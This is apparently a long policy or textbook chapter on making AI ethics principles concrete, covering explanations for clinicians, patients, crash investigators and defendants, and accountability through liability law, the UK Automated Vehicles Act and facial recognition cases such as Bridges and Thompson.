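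In Green's scheme, an algorithm's role depends on how trustworthy it is and how much individual judgement the decision requires. A trustworthy algorithm may largely make the decisions that need little judgement. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgement, people should decide alone. In between, people remain in charge by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. Scoring mammograms is close to the first kind of task. Stopping someone on the street requires judgement however accurate the software is, so a police force would have to show that alerts lead its officers to make better stops.

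Institutional review has its own weaknesses. Councillors may know less about the software than the company selling it. They also approve the system as it is on the day of the vote, but reviewers later get tired, staff leave and providers update their software. Having approval lapse after a year or two unless the agency produces new results from planted cases would solve part of this problem. It would also give the agency a reason to keep testing its reviewers after the initial enthusiasm fades.

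## Deciding what must be explained, and to whom

A radiologist who is supposed to catch an AI system's mistakes needs some basis for judging its output, and AI guidelines often rest on the assumption that an explanation will provide one. A patient, a crash investigator and someone the police have arrested may also want explanations, each for a different decision. The principle that a system must be explainable becomes a requirement only when it specifies who needs the explanation and for what decision. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) advises public bodies to look first at the context, the potential impact and the needs of the domain.

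| Audience | Decision | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Whether to trust this output | The region the software marked; how often it is right about similar images |
| Patient | Whether to accept screening or treatment | Whether the clinic uses software, how well it works, and who has the final say |
| Crash investigator | What caused the crash, and whether it could happen again | Sensor data, the software's classifications and its commands to the car |
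| Suspect or defendant | Whether and how to contest the evidence | Both images, the error rate, and the other evidence |
| Judge | How much weight to give an output | What the system predicts, how well, and what it leaves out |

### Two explanations of one alarm

The main techniques are easiest to understand on a model small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a simple sepsis alarm uses only a patient's age and blood level of lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues get too little oxygen. The model first calculates the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk:

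log-odds = −4 + 0.8 × lactate + 1 if the patient is over 65

It then converts the log-odds *x* into a risk, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). For a patient over 65 with a lactate of 3, the log-odds are −4 + 2.4 + 1 = −0.6 and the risk is 35 per cent. This is above the alarm's threshold of 30 per cent, so the alarm sounds.

Feature attribution divides the result among the inputs. With a baseline of zero, lactate contributes 2.4 and age contributes 1. But no patient has a lactate of zero, so many methods use an average patient as the baseline instead. The table shows the attributions for the same patient using averages from two invented comparison groups.

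| | General wards | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Average lactate | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Share of patients over 65 | 40% | 20% |
| Average log-odds | −2.40 | −1.56 |
| Contribution of lactate | +1.20 | +0.16 |
| Contribution of age | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| This patient's log-odds | −0.60 | −0.60 |

For the same patient, model and risk, the main reason for the alarm is lactate when the patient is compared with patients on the general wards, but age when the comparison is with patients in intensive care. A hospital that requires the screen to show "the main factors" therefore also has to specify the comparison group.

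A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. A risk of 30 per cent corresponds to log-odds of about −0.85, which a patient over 65 reaches at a lactate of 2.7. The alarm would not sound below that level, or for a younger patient with a lactate of 3, whose risk would be 17 per cent. If the laboratory's measurement could be off by 0.3, a nurse can see that the alarm depends on a borderline value and that it makes sense to repeat the test.

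Neither explanation shows whether the model is right. If only 10 per cent of patients with these values had sepsis, the model would be badly wrong, but the contributions and the counterfactual would stay the same. The explanations also don't show what the model leaves out. An epileptic seizure can raise lactate without any infection, and this model has no input for seizures. They don't describe causes either, so a treatment that lowered lactate to 2.6 would stop the alarm but might not cure the infection.

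### Explaining larger models

The two-factor alarm is an interpretable model, because anyone can read the whole calculation. Software that reads mammograms typically has millions of parameters, so developers add a separate method that gives an approximate account, known as a post hoc explanation, of each output. *Advancing ethical AI in healthcare through interpretability* (Ning, Liu and Liu, 2025) describes the common tools. LIME and SHAP approximate a prediction as a sum of contributions, much like those in the table. For images, Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the regions most relevant to the output.

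Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black box models are often unreliable. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model may rely on different information from the model. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with a simple model and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

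Heat maps are also incomplete because they show where the relevant pixels are but not how the software used them. Rudin gives the example of a dog picture whose heat map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its heat map for "transverse flute". If a heat map highlights a lump on a mammogram, the radiologist still can't tell whether the software responded to the lump's ragged edge or to a metal clip from an earlier biopsy.

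Explanations can also change when performance does not. Ning and colleagues note that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how much they rely on each input. After a routine update, a doctor might therefore see different "main reasons" for the same score. Ning and colleagues recommend examining many near-optimal models together to find which inputs matter in all of them.

### Should medicine require explanations?

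The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always used treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was wrong. London argues that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models leads to avoidable deaths. He would instead limit each AI system to tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, and compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' outcomes.

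Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) examine the techniques in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* and reach a similar conclusion. They consider current methods unlikely to create justified trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability.

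Rudin agrees that post hoc explanations are unreliable, but concludes that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. These models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age and lactate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

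Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. But a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could see and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for another purpose.

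London is right about where the mistake would lie, but testing the network on past records would not have revealed it, because those records contain the same pattern. A trial might have revealed it only after patients were harmed, whereas someone reading the weights could notice it beforehand. Inspection and testing catch different errors, so a hospital with an equally accurate interpretable model has little reason to give up inspection. Such a model may well be available for a sepsis alarm that uses a dozen measurements. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images, so London's argument is stronger for mammograms. It also matters whether a doctor makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but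 not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What explanations do to doctors' decisions

The dispute would matter less if explanations helped doctors notice wrong outputs. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model.

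About half of the participants also saw heat maps. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, and that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Without AI, the participants were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

| Model | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
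|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This does not rule out a useful benefit, but even with a 7.2-point improvement, participants would have been less accurate than without any AI. When a model is biased, a heat map helps only if the doctor understands what it represents and recognises that the highlighted area is irrelevant.

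Other results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Only two of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinics.

Part of the reason may be that explanations make all advice more persuasive, including wrong advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised participants' acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent). Such explanations can still improve average accuracy, because most advice from a good system is right, but they don't protect people when the system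 is wrong.

Citations had a much larger effect on the 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). When their first answer was wrong, they adopted correct advice 34 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 per cent with one. When their first answer was right, they resisted wrong advice 92 per cent of the time without a citation but only 35 per cent with one. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so citations may not explain the whole gap. Still, a busy doctor could plausibly treat a reference as evidence without reading it.

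An explanation may also seem to help when the real improvement is in the advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, now an old model, were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it produced the reasoning, in 80 per cent of cases compared with 75. In cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference, although this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most.

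The form of the explanation seems to matter. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations in clinical terms than with predictions alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not statistically significant. A heat map gives neurosurgeons much less to check than a statement about a mole's border gives dermatologists, who can compare it with the mole.

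*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors justify decisions they have made with AI. The risk for patients is that a doctor may repeat a reason that played no part in the software's output. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, contend that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests at all. A woman deciding whether to attend screening has little use for a heat map, but she may want to know how many cancers the clinic misses with and without the software. If the clinic calls her back, the radiologist should be able to point to something in the image, or admit that the software's score is the only reason.

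For software that reads mammograms, the most valuable things to demand are test results for women like those the clinic screens, a list of known weaknesses, and marked regions that radiologists can examine themselves. Hospitals should choose an interpretable model where one performs as well as an opaque one. A supplier that presents an explanation as a safeguard against errors should have to show, in a trial with deliberately wrong outputs, that clinicians reject more of those outputs when they see the explanation.

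### Reconstructing a crash

A driverless taxi makes its decisions too quickly for anyone to use an explanation at the time. Explanations are useful afterwards, when investigators want to know what the sensors picked up, how the software interpreted it and what the car then did. These explanations depend on the records the car kept.

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a collision. The EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. Federal rules in the United States don't require recorders, but they specify what a recorder must store if a manufacturer installs one. Previously, the required data included speed and braking for the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 the federal road safety agency adopted a rule that increases this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, in later models. At 44 miles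 per hour, a car travels about 10 metres between readings at the old rate and 2 metres at the new one.

These recorders suit cars with human drivers. Investigators of the Uber crash in Tempe could trace the software's changing classifications of Elaine Herzberg only because the test car had logged them. An ordinary recorder would have shown little more than speed and braking. One that stored five seconds would also have missed the first detection, 5.6 seconds before the impact.

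Some newer rules are specific to automated driving:

| Rule | What the car must store | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping with a driver | The times at which the system was on, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision | Whether the person or the system was driving |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | A similar log, which also covers requests to and from remote operators | Whether staff were involved, and when |
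| California's Vehicle Code | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, in a read-only format; the data must survive for three years | What the car could have detected |

Together, these rules cover what the sensors registered and the car's main actions. In Tempe, the software failed in the steps in between, such as classifying each object and planning a path, and none of the rules clearly requires a company to keep a record of those steps.

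With a complete log, engineers can replay the scene through the same software with one thing changed. For the Tempe crash, they could test whether the car would have braked in time if the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions. This gives a counterfactual explanation like the one for lactate, but only if the company has kept the exact version of the software.

Investigators also need access to the records. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise did not at first show it the footage of the dragging. A later technical review found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it was programmed to leave the lane. From the start,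 Cruise controlled the data needed to explain the dragging.

A licensing authority should therefore require taxi companies to store the sensor data, the software's classifications, its planned paths, its commands, any messages from remote staff and the software version, all with synchronised timestamps. Investigators should get these records directly and be allowed to have the scene replayed under their supervision. The same duty should apply to sudden emergency stops, so that investigators can learn about a fault before it causes a collision. The recordings also show bystanders, so the authority should limit how long companies keep them and who may see them.

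### Contesting a score

When a public body or a company uses a score against someone, that person needs an explanation to contest it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the score came from COMPAS, whose maker treated the weights of its factors as a trade secret. Eric Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process, because a defendant cannot challenge the accuracy of a secret calculation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, partly because Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the score. But it ordered that reports containing such scores warn judges that the calculation is secret, that the tool had not been validated in Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it rates minority offenders too high.

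Checking the inputs is a weak substitute for checking the calculation. In the sepsis example, a patient could confirm an age of 70 and a lactate of 3 without learning that age adds 1 to the log-odds. Rudin notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). A defendant who finds such an error cannot show whether it affected the score. The secret formula may also be no more accurate than a simple public one, because Rudin reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending equally well.

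European law entitles people to more explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

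The court held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different could be enough. By this standard, a sepsis patient would learn more from "below 2.7 the alarm would not have sounded" than from the equation for the log-odds.

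With a counterfactual, however, she still has to trust the agency to be honest. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted her to receive the formula, the values assigned to her and a list of scores from the months before and after hers, so that she could verify the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not go that far. It held that a company invoking trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. In a case like Loomis's, this approach would at least have let a judge see the weights.

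The judgment covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. However, the court had already held that a credit score counts as such a decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The judgment also does not cover police investigations of crimes, which fall under a separate directive instead of the GDPR.

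Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision. Someone can demand an explanation when a deployer has based a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right, and systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Article 86 requires less detail than the Court of Justice did. A police force could arguably comply by stating that software flagged a face and an officer confirmed the match, which would give the person little to contest.

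### Explaining a face match

A facial recognition match is hard to explain because the numbers behind it don't correspond to features people would recognise, such as a scar or a wide nose. The similarity score is also easy to misread, because a score of 0.64 doesn't mean there is a 64 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person.

How much a match proves depends partly on how many faces the police searched. If the software wrongly matches one face in a million, a search of ten million photographs will produce about ten false matches. Those people will all look somewhat like the suspect, so a witness picking the same person from a set of photographs is weaker confirmation than it seems. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone records that place the person at the scene, would be better.

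American courts have begun to require such evidence. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested a man for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. A federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has not yet established the facts, but according to the complaint, the department's policy at the time treated matches only as leads.

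Other forces seem to have had the same problem. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers who treated possible matches as enough for an arrest. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a woman who spent six months in jail and alleges that police in North Dakota had no corroborating evidence.

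The duty to disclose how police obtained a facial recognition match is less settled. In England and Wales, police must tell people why they are arresting them, and prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. These duties predate facial recognition, so disclosure depends on someone realising that the match threshold or the other possible matches could matter. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defence was entitled to details of the search, including the software's error rates and the other candidates it had returned. If police use a match only to find a suspect and prosecutors don't present it at trial, the defence may not learn that there was a search.

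Police should therefore have to disclose every facial recognition search that contributed to an arrest or charge. The defence should receive both images, the similarity score and threshold, the size of the database, the full list of candidates, and the error rates at that threshold for people of the defendant's sex and ethnic group. It also needs to know who compared the images and what evidence police had that did not depend on the match. With the candidate list, a defendant who was the ninth closest match could ask what police did about the eight closer matches.

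If officers stop someone after a live facial recognition alert and then let them go, that person will never see a court file. The officer should tell them that software flagged them as resembling someone on a watchlist, and give them a written reference number. They can use the number later to find out whether the same photograph has caused other false alerts, and to ask the force to remove it.

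## Assigning accountability

A passer-by whom police stop by mistake can do little with a reference number unless somebody has to reply and faces consequences if the reply is poor. Political scientists use "accountability" in roughly this sense. Under Mark Bovens's 2007 definition, one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first party may face consequences. To turn the principle into a requirement, an organisation must therefore decide who answers to whom, for what, and with what consequences.

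Many arrangements leave out one of these answers. A police force that publishes its false alerts is being transparent, but it is not accountable if no number of false alerts would have consequences for the force. A hospital that appoints a "responsible AI lead" has named who answers, but the appointment changes little if the lead cannot withdraw the software and reports to nobody who can. What a person answers for must also match what they control. A radiologist can answer for how carefully they looked at an image, but not for the images a company used to train its software.

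### Does a learning system leave nobody responsible?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". It is fair to hold someone responsible for an event only if they could have known what would happen and had some control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets both conditions because it decided in advance how the machine would behave, though an operator who ignores the manual becomes responsible instead. But a machine that keeps learning follows rules that nobody wrote. Neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so neither meets the conditions when it causes harm. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

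Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap appears depends more on human choices than on the technology. A company chooses how long to test a product and whether it keeps learning after it is sold, and legislators choose who pays when it fails. The law has also long held people liable for things they could not predict. In many countries, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog has never bitten anyone before.

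This reply works well for the three systems here. Their makers usually freeze the software before release and change it in numbered versions, so it does not learn while in use. The total harm may also be quite predictable even when nobody can predict a single case. In the MASAI trial, radiologists working with software missed about one cancer in five, though no one can say which woman's cancer a clinic will miss. It is reasonable to hold a company or clinic accountable for the result if it knows this figure and still sells or uses the software.

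Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that AI can create four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no official who can account for it to citizens, or nobody who recognised a duty to prevent it. Compulsory insurance compensates the victim but closes none of these gaps. When a harm results from many small, reasonable decisions, perhaps no individual deserves blame, and blaming someone anyway would be unjust. Institutions can still require someone to explain the harm and put it right.

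### The clinician in the middle

In *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026) sorted 187 articles on medical AI by their main ethical subject. Responsibility and accountability accounted for about 16 per cent, and transparency and explainability for about twice that share. These shares are rough because the team chose the articles by counting keywords in titles and abstracts. The team also found significant gaps in the literature on the responsibility of organisations.

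The manufacturer and the hospital control most of what happens in a screening clinic. The manufacturer chooses the training images and when to update the software. The hospital decides which product to buy, what score triggers a second reading, and how many examinations a radiologist must read in an hour. The radiologist controls only the reading, but signs the report and is the only one of the three who can lose a professional licence. The hospital usually pays the damages, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence.

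The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can protect a technical system in the same way, by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Many doctors would be poorly equipped to prevent such a failure. Surveys that Martinho and colleagues cite found that 47.2 per cent of physicians had little or no familiarity with the available AI tools.

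Software may also add to radiologists' legal risk even when it works. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if AI had flagged it than if the radiologist had worked without AI. This encourages needless recalls. If 1 in 30 flagged examinations contains a cancer, a radiologist who fears being sued for dismissing the wrong flag will recall all 30 women, including the 29 without cancer, and the clinic will lose the benefit of the radiologist's judgement.

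Hospitals can reduce this risk without waiting for new laws. They can accept in writing that they, not the radiologist, are responsible for the threshold and the workload. They can also promise to support any radiologist who dismissed a flag and recorded a sensible reason. A hospital that refuses to do this probably expects the radiologist to take the blame for failures they had little control over.

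### What the new product liability rules change

Patients can also sue the manufacturer. Product liability is strict, so the patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The EU's rules date from 1985. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

| | 1985 directive | New directive |
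|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Unclear if sold separately from a device | Yes, including AI systems and software in the cloud |
| Defects that appear after sale | The maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale | The maker is liable for its updates, and for failing to supply safety updates, while it controls the software |
| Access to evidence | Depends on national law | A court can order the maker to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible |
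| Proof | The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link | The same, but courts must presume a defect or a causal link in some situations |

The presumptions matter most for AI. A court must presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose evidence the court has ordered, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption. The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's requirements for medical devices, so patients cannot rely on a breach of them until August 2028. Until then they can rely on breaches of device law.

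Even so, a woman whose cancer the software missed could easily lose her claim. Software that finds most cancers will miss some even when it works as intended, so one miss does not prove a defect. She would need evidence that it performs worse than people are entitled to expect, for instance that it misses far more cancers in dense breasts than the maker disclosed. She would also have to show that the miss harmed her, which can be difficult, as a case from England, where the directive does not apply, illustrates. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a man's cancer diagnosis and reduced his chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent. He lost because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis. Some other countries, such as France, award damages for a lost chance.

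The directive also leaves negligence by hospitals and doctors to national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025. Manufacturers will therefore become easier to sue, but hospitals will not. This shifts some pressure to the manufacturer, which can fix the software. Software already on the market stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

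### Who is driving?

British law deals with the crumple zone more directly. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, any person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be guilty of an offence arising from the driving, such as speeding or running a red light.

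The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must be fit to drive, and remains responsible for duties such as insurance and making children wear seat belts. If the car signals them to take over, they have a set period to respond, after which they are responsible for the driving like any other driver. A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge. A licensed operator must oversee it, and the passengers are not responsible for the driving.

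A company whose cars break traffic law faces regulators instead of a criminal court. The regulators can order it to change the software or compensate people, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information from them, or giving them false information, is a crime for which managers can go to prison. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer must compensate anyone the car hits without waiting for this process, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

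One objection is that the punishment no longer matches the harm. A human driver who kills a pedestrian through carelessness can go to prison for up to five years. If a car kills a pedestrian because of a comparable fault in its software, the company may pay a fine without anyone being convicted. A bereaved family could feel that nobody has been held responsible for the death. But the alternative is often to convict whoever sat nearest, like the operator in the Uber case in Tempe, which does not repair the software. A regulator that can take every car with the fault off the road protects other pedestrians better.

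In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the law left the driver and the manufacturer to share responsibility for a crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot still on the accelerator. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

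Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator and admitted not watching the road. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, done too little to keep drivers attentive, and encouraged them to trust the system too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million as punishment. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

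The jury did not put all the blame on the careless driver, which is progress compared with Tempe. But the victims waited more than six years for the verdict, and the jury had no formula for choosing 33 per cent over 20 or 50. In Britain, Angulo could have claimed from the insurer at once if an authorised self-driving car had hit him. The 2019 version of Autopilot would not have qualified as self-driving, however, so McGee would not have had the user's immunity. To keep the two kinds of car distinct, the Act makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could make people think the car drives itself.

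### Bridges and the duty to check

People cannot switch to another police force, so a force has to answer mainly to courts, elected politicians and the public. The leading British case on facial recognition is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the force's cameras had scanned his face twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. Nobody could prove this, because the software deleted the data of anyone it did not match, but the courts accepted that he had been close enough to be scanned. He was not on a watchlist, and no officer stopped him. He lost in the High Court in 2019, but three of his five grounds of appeal succeeded.

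The first was privacy. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the police may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The court found that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. Officers could list people who were merely of possible interest for intelligence purposes, and they could place cameras without any reason to think that people on the list would be there.

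The force's data protection impact assessment also failed. Organisations must use this document to identify the risks to people's rights before they begin high-risk processing of personal data. The force had wrongly assumed that its policies met Article 8, so it had not properly assessed the risks or how to deal with them.

The third successful ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work could discriminate. South Wales Police lost on this ground because it had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court understood why, but held that this did not release the force from its own duty. It also held that having an officer look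 at each match before acting was not enough, since people make mistakes too.

One of the grounds that failed was proportionality. Bridges argued that the court should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned, not just on him. The judges replied that an effect that is negligible for each person does not become weighty because many people experience it. This is debatable, because a small chance of a wrongful stop may be negligible for one passer-by, but across a million it means that police will wrongly stop some of them.

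The court in Bridges declared the use unlawful but did not ban the technology, and the force did not appeal. The College of Policing later wrote national guidance on watchlists and locations. In an answer to Parliament, a policing minister explained that forces must tailor each watchlist to a specific objective and review it before every deployment (Jones, 2025, *Police*). According to Computer Weekly, the government told a parliamentary committee that this guidance and independent tests of the algorithms had resolved the issues in Bridges.

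The next major legal challenge suggests that forces learned to write better policies. *Police Professional* (2026) reports that officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, outside London Bridge station in February 2024 after the Met's cameras mistook him for someone else. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* adds that the other person was his brother, who was on a watchlist, and that officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he declined to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. In April 2026 the judges ruled for the police in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). LBC quotes them as saying that the Met's policy gives people "an adequate indication of the circumstances in which LFR will be used".

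The claim concerned the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, seven months after the stop, so the court was judging that policy more than what the officers had done to Thompson. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) also points out that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Judicial review is a poor way to hold anyone accountable for a single bad stop, though it can hold a force accountable for its policy.

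### The framework of November 2026

The government used to insist that the existing law was comprehensive. On 4 November 2026 it changed its position. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it describes the legal requirements as a "vast patchwork" and promises a specific law for England and Wales, as part of a Police Reform Bill. The main commitments are:

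- **Authorisation:** the law will give specific powers and obligations to the bodies authorised to use the technology. Use must be proportionate and based on intelligence, so police may use the cameras only where they believe wanted people could be present.
- **Safeguards:** the technology must pass rigorous independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and all forces must follow a statutory code of practice.
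- **Watchdog:** a new independent body will monitor compliance. In extreme cases it can take enforcement action that could end in a court injunction against a force.

The condition on location addresses one of the points on which South Wales Police lost in court in 2020. The watchdog matters more for accountability, because campaigners have so far had to go to court to get a force's policy examined. The watchdog will also replace several existing roles, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the full response to a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the consultation received 1,261 online forms and 588 emails, which the Home Office did not treat as representative of public opinion.

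The effect of a rule about "wanted people" depends heavily on how "wanted" is defined. According to the Home Office's own announcement, officers using facial recognition at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival stopped 86 people on the sex offenders register and arrested 7 of them for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were apparently not wanted for anything. Many people will think these stops justified, but they are hard to reconcile with such a rule unless "wanted" includes anyone the police would like to check on.

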